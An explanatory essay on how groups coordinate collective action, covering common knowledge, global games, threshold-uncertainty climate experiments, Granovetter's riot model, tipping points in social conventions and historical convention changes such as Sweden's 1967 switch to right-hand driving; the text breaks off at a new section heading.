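Suppose Anne and Ben must each build half a flood bank tonight if the river is rising. As in the stag hunt table, each loses 1 point by working and gains 2 if the bank is finished, so each works only if more than 50 per cent sure that the other will. Most nights are calm, and work on a calm night would be wasted. Only Anne can see the river. If it is rising, her computer automatically e-mails Ben's, his confirms receipt, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message is lost. Each message has a 1 per cent chance of being lost.

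If Ben receives nothing, the night is probably calm, so he stays home. If the river is rising but Anne receives no confirmation, either her message or Ben's reply got lost. Her message is slightly more likely to be the one lost, at 50.25 per cent, because his reply could get lost only if her message had arrived. Ben is at home if her message got lost, so Anne's chance of having a partner is at most 49.75 per cent, and she stays home too.

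Next, suppose Ben receives Anne's message but gets no answer to his confirmation. His confirmation is slightly more likely to have been lost than her answer. If it was lost, Anne is in the position just described and stays home, so Ben stays home too. The same argument applies to any number of messages. On a night when the river rises, the computers send about a hundred messages on average. Anne and Ben almost always both know about the danger, and each knows that the other knows, yet neither builds anything.

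This depends on the cost being at least about half the benefit. If Anne needed to be only 45 per cent sure of Ben, she could work even without a confirmation, and the reasoning would fail at its first step. The confirmations also contribute to the failure. If Anne could send one message and Ben could not reply, she would be 99 per cent sure that he had it, and he would have no unanswered reply to worry about. They could then build the bank on 99 per cent of the nights when they needed it.

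Rubinstein found it hard to believe that people who had exchanged many messages would behave this way, and few people follow such a chain for more than a few steps. But *Faulty Communication* shows that the result still holds with more realistic timing, and with more than two players who meet publicly but never all together. A village could therefore hold many small meetings and still lack what one full meeting would provide.

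### Seen by everyone at once

In *Rational Ritual*, Chwe (2001) gives an example in which eye contact solves this problem. Two co-workers are standing apart on a crowded bus when a friend on the pavement invites them both for a drink. Each wants to get off only if the other does. Even if both hear the invitation, each may doubt that the other heard it. If they are looking at each other when the friend calls, both know that both heard, and both know that they know it.

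Chwe argues that ceremonies and rallies do the same for larger groups. People sitting in a circle can see that everybody else is paying attention. A televised advertisement reaches people who know that many others are watching, whereas someone who gets a phone call has little idea who else got one. Governments can exploit this difference. When Egypt tried to raise the price of bread in 1977, there were major riots. Later governments gradually made the loaves smaller and quietly replaced some of the wheat flour with cheaper corn flour. Each customer could notice the change without knowing how many others had noticed it.

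Private opinions can stay hidden for the same reason. Chwe cites a 1972 survey in which 15 per cent of white Americans favoured racial segregation, but 72 per cent believed that most white people in their area did.

He also looked for evidence in the price of American television advertising. Some products are more attractive when other people buy them too, such as beer for a party or computers that need compatible software. Advertisers of 18 such brands paid an average of $10.20 to reach a thousand households, compared with $5.40 for 101 brands of other products, such as batteries and detergents. The first group also tended to choose more popular programmes, whose viewers know that many others are watching. After Chwe allowed for differences between the audiences, this group still paid about 20 per cent more. However, 13 of the 18 brands were beers, so the difference may have more to do with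 beer drinkers than with common knowledge.

A village experiment by Eric Arias, which Chwe (2015) describes in *Elevating Common Knowledge*, compares private and public messages more directly. Residents of a rural community in Oaxaca, Mexico, heard a radio-style soap opera against violence towards women. It had a significant effect on the attitudes of people who heard it over the village loudspeaker or at community meetings, but not on those of people who heard it on a CD player at home. This fits Chwe's theory, though people at a meeting can also discuss what they hear, and a change in attitudes is not the same as coordinated action.

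People can coordinate without common knowledge in the strict sense, which critics say no event ever achieves. *Contra Common Knowledge*, a forum essay, points out that even a prominent announcement will escape many of its intended readers. But each person only needs to be sure enough that the others know. Suppose a group of households must all turn out when a siren sounds. The siren wakes each household 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, and a household needs to be at least 50 per cent sure that all the others heard it. With two households, one that hears the siren can be 95 per cent sure that its neighbour did too. With ten, the chance that the other nine heard it is 63 per cent, which is still enough. With twenty, the chance that the other nineteen heard it is 38 per cent, which is too low.

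De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, suggest that people keep track of a few levels of who knows what about whom, and rely on an event being openly shared instead of working out the rest. Their participants read stories in which two characters learned of an event, such as a car crash, either together or separately. When the characters had witnessed it together, participants were on average 88 per cent confident that the characters knew about it, and still 73 per cent confident in statements with six levels of who knew what about whom. Asked whether beliefs with any number of levels would be justified, 63 per cent said yes for characters who had witnessed the event together. But 23 per cent also said yes when one character had learned of it without the other's knowledge, which suggests that some people will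 count on support they do not have.

### A few dollars of private doubt

Members may also be slightly unsure how much the effort will cost or what it will be worth. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme showed in 1993 that even tiny private doubts of this kind can rule out the better outcome. Economists call such situations global games.

Suppose two households will each gain $2,000 if both work on the levee. The work costs each household the same amount. Neither knows the exact figure, but each makes a private estimate that is accurate to within a few dollars. A household that estimates $2,000 or more stays home. If a household estimates $1,999, its neighbour's estimate is about equally likely to be higher or lower, so there is nearly a 50 per cent chance that the neighbour has estimated at least $2,000 and will stay home. A roughly even chance of gaining $2,000 is worth about $1,000, far less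 than the cost, so the household that estimated $1,999 also stays home.

A household with an estimate of $1,998 can work this out and faces nearly the same odds. The same reasoning applies to lower estimates, down to about $1,000, where an even chance of gaining $2,000 covers the cost. If the true cost is $1,500, neither household helps build the levee, even though both know that each would come out $500 ahead if they built it together.

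The same reasoning extends to larger groups. If all n households must work, one whose estimate is right at the cut-off can expect the others to work only if they all have lower estimates than it does. The chance of that is 1/n. Working therefore makes sense only if v/n is greater than c, or

nc < v

Since everyone must act, n is also the number needed, and the left side is the rule of thumb's product of cost and number. The rule is exactly right here, but the total cost must be less than the benefit to one member, a far stricter test than comparing it with the whole group's benefit. If each household would gain $3,000, ten households could coordinate only if the work cost each of them less than $300. For a thousand households, the limit would be $3.

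The minimum-effort experiments fit this surprisingly well. Each level of effort costs 10 cents and can return 20, so a pair is exactly at the limit and any larger group is beyond it. Pairs mostly succeeded, groups of three had mixed results, and groups of six or more nearly always failed. But the players all had the same payoff table, so they were unsure about each other rather than about what the effort was worth.

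The result also depends on households relying on their own estimates. If they all trust a published figure much more than their own, both outcomes become possible again, and they may coordinate on building the levee. Doubt about how many people must act causes further problems.

### When a hint or a promise is enough

People often coordinate without a meeting or a chain of confirmations. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling asked people to name heads or tails, with both partners winning only if they named the same one. Of 42 people, 36 chose heads. He also asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York without having arranged a place or time. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and almost all chose noon. Schelling called such obvious choices focal points.

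The two choices in the coin game were equally risky, so players only had to guess which one their partner would find more obvious. In the minimum-effort game, 7 is also an obvious choice, since everyone earns the most if everyone picks it. Large groups abandon it because a player who chooses 7 loses money if anyone else cautiously picks a lower number. A focal point can help people coordinate, but it may not be enough when the obvious choice is risky.

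*Ten Isn't Large! Group Size and Coordination in a Large-Scale Experiment* (2020) shows that a public announcement is not always enough to coordinate a large group. Players in a game about a bank run decided whether to leave their money in the bank, which could pay more but was risky if others withdrew. They also saw public announcements that contained no information about the bank's finances but that they could use to coordinate. When the better outcome was risky enough, groups of ten settled on many different patterns, including the best outcome and following the announcements, while groups of more than 80 always settled on the safest choice and ignored the announcements.

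A promise to work is believable in the stag hunt because a neighbour who plans to stay home gets 2 points whatever the other household does, so she gains nothing by lying. If half a bank gave her some protection, she would want the other household to build its half even if she never built hers, and her promise would be less believable. Small groups can usually hear from everybody and judge whether each person means it. In a large group that needs every member, one silent or unconvincing person can make the rest hold back.

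## Not knowing how much action is enough

In the levee example so far, the villagers know that six households are enough. But they may not know how high the river will rise, and so how much work the levee needs. Climate negotiators have a similar problem, because nobody knows exactly how much warming would make an ice sheet collapse.

### Six players and a target

Researchers study such problems with the collective-risk game, which Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced in 2008. Six players receive €40 each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts €0, €2 or €4 into a shared account. If the account holds at least €120 at the end, the players keep whatever money they have left. If it holds less, they risk losing all of that money. Either way, nobody gets their contributions back.

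An equal split is €20 each, or €2 a round. Milinski and colleagues tested ten groups at each of three risk levels. The last two columns show what a player can expect to take home.

| Risk of losing everything if the group falls short | Groups that reached €120 | If everyone gives €20 | If nobody gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 of 10 | €20 | €4 |
| 50% | 1 of 10 | €20 | €20 |
| 10% | 0 of 10 | €20 | €36 |

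At a 10 per cent risk, players do better on average by giving nothing, so it is unsurprising that every group fell short. At 50 per cent, giving an equal share and giving nothing have the same average payoff. The result at 90 per cent is disappointing because half the groups missed a target they all knew, even though an equal split would have left everyone five times as well off on average as giving nothing.

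### Hiding the target

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested how precisely a group must know its target. They put 500 German students in groups of ten. Each player could give up to 20 poker chips, ten costing 10 cents each and ten costing €1 each. Every chip given paid each of the ten players 5 cents. If the group's total fell below the threshold, each player lost €15. Players first proposed a group target and pledged their own contributions, both non-binding. Then they all gave once, at the same time.

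In one condition, players knew that the threshold was 150 chips. In the others, they knew only that it lay within a range and that every number in the range was equally likely. A computer drew the threshold after they had contributed. Each condition had ten groups.

| Threshold | Average total given | Players who gave at least what they pledged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 151 | 98% | 8 groups avoided the loss |
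| 145–155 | 154 | 80% | 4 groups were sure to avoid it; 6 had a 30–80% chance |
| 140–160 | 117 | 55% | No group had any chance |
| 135–165 | 113 | 46% | No group had any chance |
| 100–200 | 77 | 18% | 1 group had a 7% chance |

The average threshold was 150 chips in every condition, so the rule of thumb, applied to averages, predicts that all five tasks are equally hard. But groups usually succeeded when the range of possible thresholds was 10 chips wide and always failed when it was 20.

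The first and last rows come from an experiment that Barrett and Dannenberg published in 2012. They also told players the exact threshold but left them unsure how large the loss would be, and this did little harm. That makes sense, because a loss that is equally likely to be €10 or €20 averages €15, so players have about as much reason to contribute as they would with a known loss of €15.

### Why a blurred target brings back free riding

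Suppose the players know the threshold is 150 and the other nine give 15 chips each. A player who keeps her five expensive chips saves €4.75, after subtracting the 5 cents each chip would have returned to her. But without those chips the group misses the threshold, and she loses €15.

Suppose the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, and nine of the ten players give all their chips. If the tenth keeps her ten expensive chips, she saves €9.50 and raises the chance of the loss by only ten percentage points, which costs her €1.50 on average. So she keeps them, as does everyone else who reasons this way. If nobody gives anything, each player ends up losing €4, whereas each would have finished with €10 if all ten had given everything.

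In general, if the range is w chips wide, one more chip within it reduces the chance of the loss by 1/w. This is worth 15/w euros to the giver, and an expensive chip costs her 95 cents on balance. Giving it is in her own interest only if

15/w ≥ 0.95, or w ≤ 15.8

According to theory that Barrett (2013) set out before the experiment, players face something like a stag hunt when the range is narrow and a prisoner's dilemma when it is wide. The theory puts the dividing line between ranges of 10 and 20 chips, which is where behaviour changed.

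Players' promises changed too. When the threshold's range was 100 to 200, they proposed a group total of 166 chips on average and then gave 77. In a questionnaire afterwards, players with a known or nearly known threshold said they had pledged mainly to show what they intended to give, while those with wider ranges said they had done so mainly to get others to give more.

These results give little reason to expect that steady scientific progress will bring steadily more cooperation. Narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20 raised giving by half, but every group still failed. Barrett told Climate Central that uncertainty about real climate thresholds would have to fall almost to zero to remove the incentive to free ride, and that this will never happen.

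In his formula, however, the line depends on the stakes. If each player stood to lose €150 instead of €15, the line would be at 158 chips, and even the range from 100 to 200 would be narrow enough. The threat of a large enough loss can therefore make cooperation worthwhile for each player even when the threshold is very uncertain, although the players would still have to coordinate.

### A warning halfway through

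Barrett and Dannenberg's players decided once and knew from the start how uncertain the threshold was, but countries act repeatedly and may learn more as they go. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, therefore tested what happens when better information arrives late. They used Milinski's game with 240 people in groups of six, each with 40 Australian dollars. Players could announce targets and pledges before the first and sixth rounds, and a group that fell short of the threshold lost 90 per cent of its remaining money for certain.

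Some groups knew the threshold was $120. The rest knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Before the sixth round, some of these groups unexpectedly received a narrower range.

| What players knew about the threshold | Average total given | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|---|
| $120 throughout | $119 | 90% |
| $0–240 throughout | $101 | 42% |
| $0–240, then $84–156 | $109 | 38% |
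| $0–240, then $108–132 | $124 | 61% |

The more precise warning clearly raised giving in the second half of the game. It also seems to have improved the chance of success, but with only ten groups in each condition this could be luck. The vaguer warning made no significant difference to that giving or the chance of success.

Groups that never received a warning did much better than Barrett and Dannenberg's groups with the widest range. Hurlstone and colleagues suggest that seeing what others gave in each round may have helped. The difference in ranges also mattered, because every dollar reduced the danger from the start when the threshold could be as low as $0, whereas the first 100 chips in the chip game did nothing to prevent the loss.

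Only two of the ten groups with the precise warning reached $132, the amount that guaranteed safety. Reaching it would have cost each player $22, just $2 more than an equal share of $120. Hurlstone and colleagues find this lack of caution worrying, but it is close to how selfish players would act. By the researchers' own calculation, such players would stop at about $125, because whoever contributes the last few dollars pays for them alone, while the protection is shared by all six.

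Real warnings may also arrive too late. The best way to find out where a tipping point lies is to get closer to it, and by then a country may have little time left to cut its emissions.

All these players at least knew that every threshold in the range was equally likely. According to *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns*, some studies find that not knowing the odds makes groups do worse, while others find no significant effect.

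### Paying to find out

Better information usually costs money, and someone has to decide to buy it. Fernández Domingos, Ichinose and colleagues (2026), in *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas*, modelled groups of eight in which each member can give a tenth of their money. The group needs anywhere from zero to eight contributors, and members can pay to find out how many. If too few contribute, everyone risks losing their money. The model tracks which habits spread in a population of 100 people who tend to copy others who are doing better.

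Information is worth buying only if it might change what the buyer does. Suppose contributing costs someone €10 and two thresholds for success are equally likely. At the first threshold, her contribution has a good chance of deciding the outcome, so it is worth €27 to her before the cost. At the second, it has no chance of doing so and is worth nothing. If she contributes without knowing the threshold, she gains €17 half the time and loses €10 the other half, an average gain of €3.50. If she knows the threshold, she contributes only at the first, and her average gain is €8.50. Knowing the threshold is therefore worth €5 to her.

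Knowing how much action is enough can never be worth more than the €10 cost of contributing. For someone who would contribute anyway, this information can save at most a wasted €10. Someone who would otherwise give nothing must expect that contributing without it would lose her at least as much as she would gain. Since she cannot lose more than €10 by contributing, the information cannot gain her more than €10 either.

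In the simulations, information that cost a tenth as much as contributing made groups more successful at nearly every level of risk. When it cost as much as contributing, few people bought it, and the option to buy tended to make groups less successful.

Even cheap information usually changed average earnings little. One reason is that the simulated buyers used it crudely. Some contributed whenever the group needed at least four people, without considering whether their own contribution was likely to matter. They would have earned more by always or never contributing, even if the information had been free. But several buyers acting on the same information could together determine whether a group succeeded, so other members benefited from purchases that were unprofitable for the buyers.

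Fernández Domingos and colleagues then let buyers share what they learned with their group. A single purchase could now guide all eight members, and cooperation emerged at lower levels of risk. But the information had become a public good that members could free ride on. At lower levels of risk, buyers earned less than the members who relied on them, so each member would rather someone else paid. This is a volunteer's dilemma, like closing the sluice gate. At higher levels of risk, buyers earned more on average than the members who relied on them. Those members contributed nothing if nobody in their group had bought the information.

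When people could share information through a network as well as buy it, groups succeeded more often even though fewer people bought it. But having fewer buyers let false reports that no contributions were needed spread further. These reports misled only people who relied on others for information. False reports from the best-connected people did up to three times as much damage as those from people chosen at random. Groups recovered once the false sources were gone.

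These results come from simulated people with a few fixed habits. An experiment with real people by Yan Xu and Lennart Stangenberg (2025), which Fernández Domingos and colleagues cite, offers some support. Groups provided a threshold public good more often when players could pay to learn the threshold, and more often still when others could see who had paid.

### From students to states

In *How well do economic games model collective climate action?*, Martin, Timmons and Lunn (2026) reviewed 165 studies of climate games. They credit the games with improving our understanding of cooperation, partly because researchers can change one factor at a time. This is also the main strength of Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, which varied only the width of the range and found that behaviour changed where theory predicted.

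But 109 of the 165 studies took place in laboratories, and 92 used only students. Most games began with no history of cooperation and gave players no chance to communicate. They usually asked players to give money, although much climate action means giving up something harmful, such as a flight. Martin and colleagues also object that threshold games typically end in either catastrophe or safety, whereas emissions cuts change the likelihood of many outcomes. If damage rises gradually, or if there are many tipping points, a country that misses one target still has a reason to keep cutting emissions.

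What people do in a game may also be a poor guide to what they do elsewhere. Goeschl, Kettner and colleagues (2020), in *How much can we learn about voluntary climate action*, had the same people play a public goods game without a threshold and decide how much to give towards real cuts in carbon dioxide. In the standard version of the game, the two choices were unrelated. They were more closely related when the game's incentives were more like those of climate change, especially among students. People who were not students gave more in both tasks, so experiments on students may underestimate the public's generosity.

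Rocha, Schill and colleagues (2020) paid 256 Colombian fishers roughly a working wage in the experiment reported in *Cooperation in the face of thresholds, risk, and uncertainty*, so the complaint that players risk only pocket money applies less to it. Groups of four could talk while they shared a stock of 50 fish. In some groups, a climate event could make the stock recover more slowly whenever fewer than 28 fish remained. Fishers who faced this danger caught less, and cooperation did not break down even when they did not know how likely the event was. This is consistent with the chip experiment, because the fishers knew that the threshold was 28 and were unsure only whether crossing it would slow the stock's recovery. That is closer to the kind of doubt that Barrett and Dannenberg also found fairly harmless.

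None of these experiments can show how precisely governments would need to know a real tipping point. Hurlstone and colleagues suggest that uncertainty may have to fall to somewhere between 30 and 10 per cent of the threshold, but the percentage varies with the size of the group. In Barrett and Dannenberg's formula, the widest tolerable range depends on what one player stands to lose and what a chip costs that player, so it does not grow with the group. If a thousand players faced the same costs and losses and needed 15,000 chips between them, the range could still be only about 16 chips wide, or 0.1 per cent of the threshold, compared with about 10 per cent for a group of ten. The chip game is therefore a better guide to talks among a few large emitters than to the choices of millions of people, each of whom would need far more precise information before contributing seemed worthwhile.

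## How conventions change

In many of the games described so far, people must decide before they know what others will do. Outside the laboratory, they can often wait and watch, and each person who acts may lead another to join. This matters most for conventions, which are practices that people follow mainly because others do, such as driving on one side of the road.

### A hundred people in a square

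In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each has a personal threshold, the number of others who must riot before she will join. (This differs from the threshold m, the number an effort needs to succeed.) The risk of arrest falls as the crowd grows, and a person's threshold is the point where joining becomes worth the risk to her.

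Suppose each person in a crowd of 100 has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in, and that the thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. But if the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would riot alone. Granovetter remarked that newspapers would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a demented troublemaker in the second, though the crowds differ by only one person's threshold.

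In general, let F(x) be the share of people whose thresholds are x or less, and let rₜ be the share who have joined by step t. Then

rₜ₊₁ = F(rₜ)

and the riot stops growing where F(r) = r. Granovetter also considered thresholds that follow a bell curve around an average of 25. By his equation, about 4 people riot if the standard deviation, a measure of how much the thresholds vary, is 12. If it is 13, nearly everyone does.

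A crowd's average enthusiasm is a poor guide to what it will do. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, point out that 100 people who would each join a single rioter will do nothing if nobody will go first. But they also found that the chain of people joining one after another is less fragile when people are a little unpredictable. In one version of their model, a person who needs to see two rioters before joining still joins about 45 per cent of the time after seeing only one, so being one rioter short seldom delays the crowd for long. Chance behaviour can even start a riot that nobody was quite ready to start, particularly in a large group.

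### When early contributors bring in others

Granovetter's riot grows because each person who joins makes joining safer for the next. *A Theory of the Critical Mass* (Oliver, Marwell and Teixeira, 1985) showed that early contributions can also have the opposite effect. In its example, a neighbourhood of 1,000 homes is about to lose its school, which would lower home values by an average of $20,000. Spending $100,000 on a lawyer would certainly save the school, and spending less might.

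Suppose the first $10,000 makes success 90 per cent likely, because the school board is easily frightened. That chance is worth $18,000 to each owner, so any one of them would gain by paying the $10,000 alone. The next $10,000 raises the chance by only two percentage points, which is worth $400 to each owner, so nobody pays it. The first contribution benefits all the owners and leaves the rest with less reason to give.

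Now suppose the board ignores everything short of a full court case, which still costs $100,000, and the first $10,000 raises the chance of success by only 1.56 percentage points. That increase is worth $312 to an owner with $20,000 at stake, so nobody wants to give first. But each contribution makes the next one more valuable. An owner with $30,000 at stake would lose $9,532 by giving $10,000 if nobody followed, but would gain $20,000 if his contribution led others to give the remaining $90,000. Oliver and colleagues use the term critical mass for the few people who make large contributions while most do little or nothing. Those few set off a chain of contributions only in this second case.

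One member with far more to lose than the rest, like the mill in the levee village, may be enough to start collective action. Where nobody has so much at stake, the first contributors have to find each other. *Homophily, networks, and critical mass* (Centola, 2013) presents a model in which small groups of acquaintances can start a movement if every member agrees to act. Close-knit networks of people with similar interests make this easier, while ties between distant groups sometimes make it harder. Centola cites research that traced the beginnings of the 1989 East German protests to friends, colleagues and neighbours who trusted one another.

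A higher cost per participant can also set off a chain, the reverse of what the rule of thumb predicts. Mutluer (2024) proved this in *Leading by Example Among Equals* for people who decide in turn, without knowing how many participants they need. Suppose three people would each gain $1,000 from a successful protest. There is a 50 per cent chance that the protest needs one person, a 26 per cent chance that it needs two and a 24 per cent chance that it needs three. Before deciding, each person can see whether the protest has already succeeded.

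If joining costs $250, the first person stays home. She knows that the other two will join if necessary, so her help would add only 24 percentage points to the chance of success, which is worth $240 to her. The protest then succeeds 76 per cent of the time. If joining costs $270 and the first person stays home, the second does too, because her help would add only 26 points, worth $260. Only the third joins, and the chance of success is 50 per cent. But if the first person joins and the protest has not yet succeeded, the others know that it needs more people, and both are willing to follow. Joining now adds 50 points, worth $500 to the first person, so she joins and the protest is certain to succeed.

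Mutluer offers this as one explanation for why repression sometimes backfires, as it did in 2013 when police violence in Istanbul's Gezi Park brought crowds onto the streets. Anger is another explanation, and the model applies only if people reason several steps ahead, but it does show that a higher cost of participating need not reduce the number of participants.

### Renaming a face

To replace a convention, some people have to break it while most still follow it. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues tested how many people that takes. They put 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, players in random pairs looked at a picture of a face and each typed a name for it. Both earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name.

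The researchers then added confederates who always used the same new name. In the five groups where confederates made up 21 per cent or less of the total, an average of only 6 per cent of the ordinary players were using the new name at the end. In the five groups where confederates made up 25 to 31 per cent, between 72 and 100 per cent of the ordinary players were using it. Two of the groups differed by only one confederate, and the new name took hold only in the group with the extra one.

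Centola and colleagues explain the result with a model in which people use whichever name they have heard more often in their last few meetings. Suppose people remember three meetings and a quarter of the names they hear are the new one. An ordinary person will then have heard the new name at least twice about 16 per cent of the time. If 10 per cent of the group always use the new name, it makes up 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.16, or about 24 per cent, of what people say. This is less than a quarter, so the name can't spread any further. If the committed minority is 12 per cent, the figure is about 26 per cent, and the name keeps spreading.

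Wyse and Foxall (2024), in *Opinion response functions are key to understanding tipping of social conventions*, worked out the mathematics for a memory of any length. If r is the share of new names that people hear, and Φ(r) is the resulting chance that an ordinary person uses the new name, the old convention survives only if the committed minority is no larger than

(r − Φ(r)) / (1 − Φ(r))

for some r below one half. With a memory of three meetings, the minority must exceed 11 per cent. With a memory of twelve, which is close to what Centola and colleagues' players seemed to have, it must exceed about 24 per cent. So people who give more weight to the past are harder to move.

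The required share hardly changes with population size, so the number of people needed grows in proportion to the population. A quarter is six people in a group of 24 and 2.5 million in a country of ten million. The experiment also does not explain why anyone would join the minority, since its confederates persisted because the researchers had told them to. Özden (2024), in *Social tipping points are probably overrated*, notes that players gained 10 cents for a match and lost 10 for a mismatch. At those rates, one of six holdouts in a group of 24 gives up about 11 cents a round at first, and ends up with a name no better than the old one.

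Özden mainly objects to activists and journalists applying the 25 per cent figure to climate change or eating meat. People are more attached to their food than to a stranger's name. He also cites research that put the tipping point for reusable cups at 50 to 65 per cent. Centola and colleagues themselves wrote that they did not expect the 25 per cent figure to be universal.

### What later experiments changed

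Later evidence is stronger for the existence of tipping points than for any one threshold. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (Ye and Zino, 2024) describes an experiment in groups of twelve, where two to four members were computer programs that first supported one option and then switched to another. Some groups followed quickly, some late and some never. The human players tended to repeat their last choice, but they also noticed which option was gaining support. A visibly growing minority may therefore persuade more people than one of the same size that has stopped growing.

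The labels on choices can matter as much as the payoffs. *Group Identities Make Fragile Tipping Points* reports an experiment from the time of the 2020 American elections. Groups first settled on one option, and the researchers then gave half of each group strong incentives to prefer the other. Groups that saw neutral labels switched quickly. Other groups saw partisan political images, which didn't affect earnings but dramatically changed behavior. According to American Economic Association slides on the finding, group identities can completely undermine tipping. Differences in what people want can also get in the way. In an experiment with 1,400 people, reported in a talk at the University of Lausanne, such differences sometimes severely limited the effect of small interventions.

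The size of the committed minority needed to change a convention varies even in populations of AI language models. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) reports that, once models had settled on a name, changing it took a larger committed minority if they were inclined to favour that name anyway. Populations of one model abandoned a name they disfavoured without any committed minority.

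In Centola and colleagues' experiment, the new name was no better than the old one. *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2021) studied norms that become harmful. Players' preferences gradually shifted away from the established behaviour, but anyone who departed from it paid a penalty. In 96 per cent of the experimental societies, a threshold model correctly predicted whether the norm would change. When players could set the penalty themselves, they set it too high, and harmful norms persisted.

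The penalty for behaving differently from others can prevent people from reaching a better norm, even though nobody pays it once everyone has changed. Suppose a person gains $1 by changing to the better behaviour, but loses $2 whenever she meets someone who behaves differently from her. If a share p of the others have changed, she expects to lose 2p by staying as she is and 2(1 − p) by changing, so she gains by changing only if p is above 25 per cent. If the penalty is $10, the threshold rises to 45 per cent. The people who changed first in the experiment tended to dislike conformity and to be more willing to take risks.

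### Four attempts to move everyone

Historical conventions differ in how much trouble arises when only some people have switched to the new one. In the first three cases below, nobody would have gained by keeping the old convention after everyone else had abandoned it.

| Change | Who had to move | Cost to each | Organiser | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving on the right, Sweden, 1967 | All road users in a country of nearly 8 million | About $15 a head in public spending, plus relearning | Parliament and a state commission | Four years to prepare, ten minutes to change sides |
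| Railway gauge, American South, 1886 | Dozens of companies with 13,000 miles of track | Moving rails, altering wheels and stopping traffic | The companies themselves | Four months to prepare, two days to do |
| End of footbinding, China | Enough families in each local marriage market | The risk that a daughter would not marry | Pledge associations, later also governments | About a generation |
| Metric units, United States, from 1975 | Over 200 million people and their employers | New tools, signs and habits | A board with no power to compel | Unfinished |

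Sweden had to move all its drivers from the left side of the road to the right at the same time. If a committed minority, such as a quarter of drivers, had switched first to set an example, they would have met the rest head on. Most Swedish cars already had the steering wheel on the left, and neighbouring Norway and Finland drove on the right, but 83 per cent of voters rejected the change in a 1955 referendum. Parliament approved it anyway in 1963. Workers prepared new signs and bus doors, and a campaign publicised the date. At 4.50 in the morning on 3 September 1967, the few vehicles allowed on the road stopped, crossed to the other side and waited until five o'clock. Accidents fell at first, probably because people drove more carefully, and later returned to their usual level.

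The switch to driving on the right was as close to common knowledge as a country is likely to get. The government had to choose the side and the day and pay for the signs, but it hardly needed to punish anyone for driving on the left afterwards.

The southern railways managed a similar change without a government. Most of their tracks were five feet wide, while most northern tracks were about three inches narrower, so goods wagons could not run straight through between the regions. A company that narrowed its tracks alone would gain a connection to the north but lose its connections to its southern neighbours. The Illinois Central, which had a strong interest in northern traffic, converted its southern line in 1881, and the Mobile and Ohio followed in 1885. This put pressure on their rivals. In February 1886, railway managers met in Atlanta and agreed on a date. Over two days around the start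 of June, tens of thousands of workers moved one rail inwards along most of the remaining lines.

The early conversions look like the start of one of Granovetter's chains, but the remaining companies converted together instead of one at a time. Many already belonged to a cartel that fixed freight rates, so they were used to meeting and making agreements. The economist Daniel Gross found that the new gauge drew freight away from steamships but did not lower prices. The cartel made the change easier, but it probably also kept customers from getting more of the benefit.

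Chinese families could give up footbinding in groups, without the whole country stopping on the same day. They bound their daughters' feet, painfully and for life, largely because women with natural feet had trouble finding husbands. Ye and Zino note that China's Manchu rulers began trying to abolish the practice in 1665, without success. The political scientist Gerry Mackie argued in 1996 that a family could not stop alone without hurting its daughters' chances of marriage, but could stop if enough families whose children might marry each other stopped together. From the 1870s, reformers founded associations whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. The members' sons were potential husbands for the members' daughters, so even a small association could protect its members from most of the disadvantage of being different.

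The change was very fast for a custom centuries old. Mackie reports that in Dingxian, a rural area south of Beijing, the share of girls with bound feet fell from 99 per cent in 1889 to 94 per cent in 1899 and zero in 1919. But the timing does not prove that the pledges caused the decline. Governments also campaigned against footbinding in the early twentieth century, and the anthropologists Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates have argued that factory-made cloth played a large part. In their view, binding kept girls sitting at home spinning and weaving, and parents had less reason for it once that work no longer paid.

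Mackie extended his theory to female genital cutting, where the evidence is less favourable. If families were coordinating, either nearly all or almost none of them should follow the practice in most communities. The American Economic Association slides cite a study of 45 communities that found no sign of this pattern. Some families may cut their daughters for reasons that would remain even if their neighbours stopped, and a pledge would do little to change their minds.

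The United States tried to convert to the metric system without a deadline or much pressure to change. The Metric Conversion Act of 1975 made conversion voluntary and created a board to coordinate it, though a government study had recommended a ten-year programme. President Reagan abolished the board in 1982. The price of new road signs alone was not a large obstacle, since a 1995 federal estimate put it at $334 million to $420 million, or less than $2 per American. Converting factories and tools would have cost much more.

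A mixture of units is also much easier to live with than a mixture of driving sides. A carpenter can keep using inches as long as his suppliers do, while a drug company uses milligrams and a food company prints both units on the packet. Many exporters and carmakers went metric for their own reasons, which didn't make it much harder for anyone else to keep using the old units. Where federal regulators set a date, whole industries switched. Wine bottles changed to metric sizes by 1979 and spirits bottles by 1980.

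None of the three successful changes was entirely spontaneous. Sweden needed an authority to appoint a day, and the railways needed to agree on one without an authority above them. Footbinding could end one marriage market at a time, and if Mackie is right, a pledge coordinated the change within each market, as the appointed day did in Sweden. Spelling comes closer to changing by itself. Ye and Zino describe how Spanish writers switched within a few years from *sólo*, meaning "only", to *solo*. A writer who drops the accent before everyone else is still understood, so nobody has to wait for a majority. Even here, the Royal Spanish Academy had advised dropping the accent in 2010.

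## Pledges, enforcement and cheaper technology

A household in the levee village may stay home because it doubts that five others will come, because six others would protect it for free, or because $1,000 is a lot to risk. Pledges and set dates reduce the doubt. Taxes and fines make staying home less profitable, and better technology lowers the cost of taking part.

### A bonus for signing

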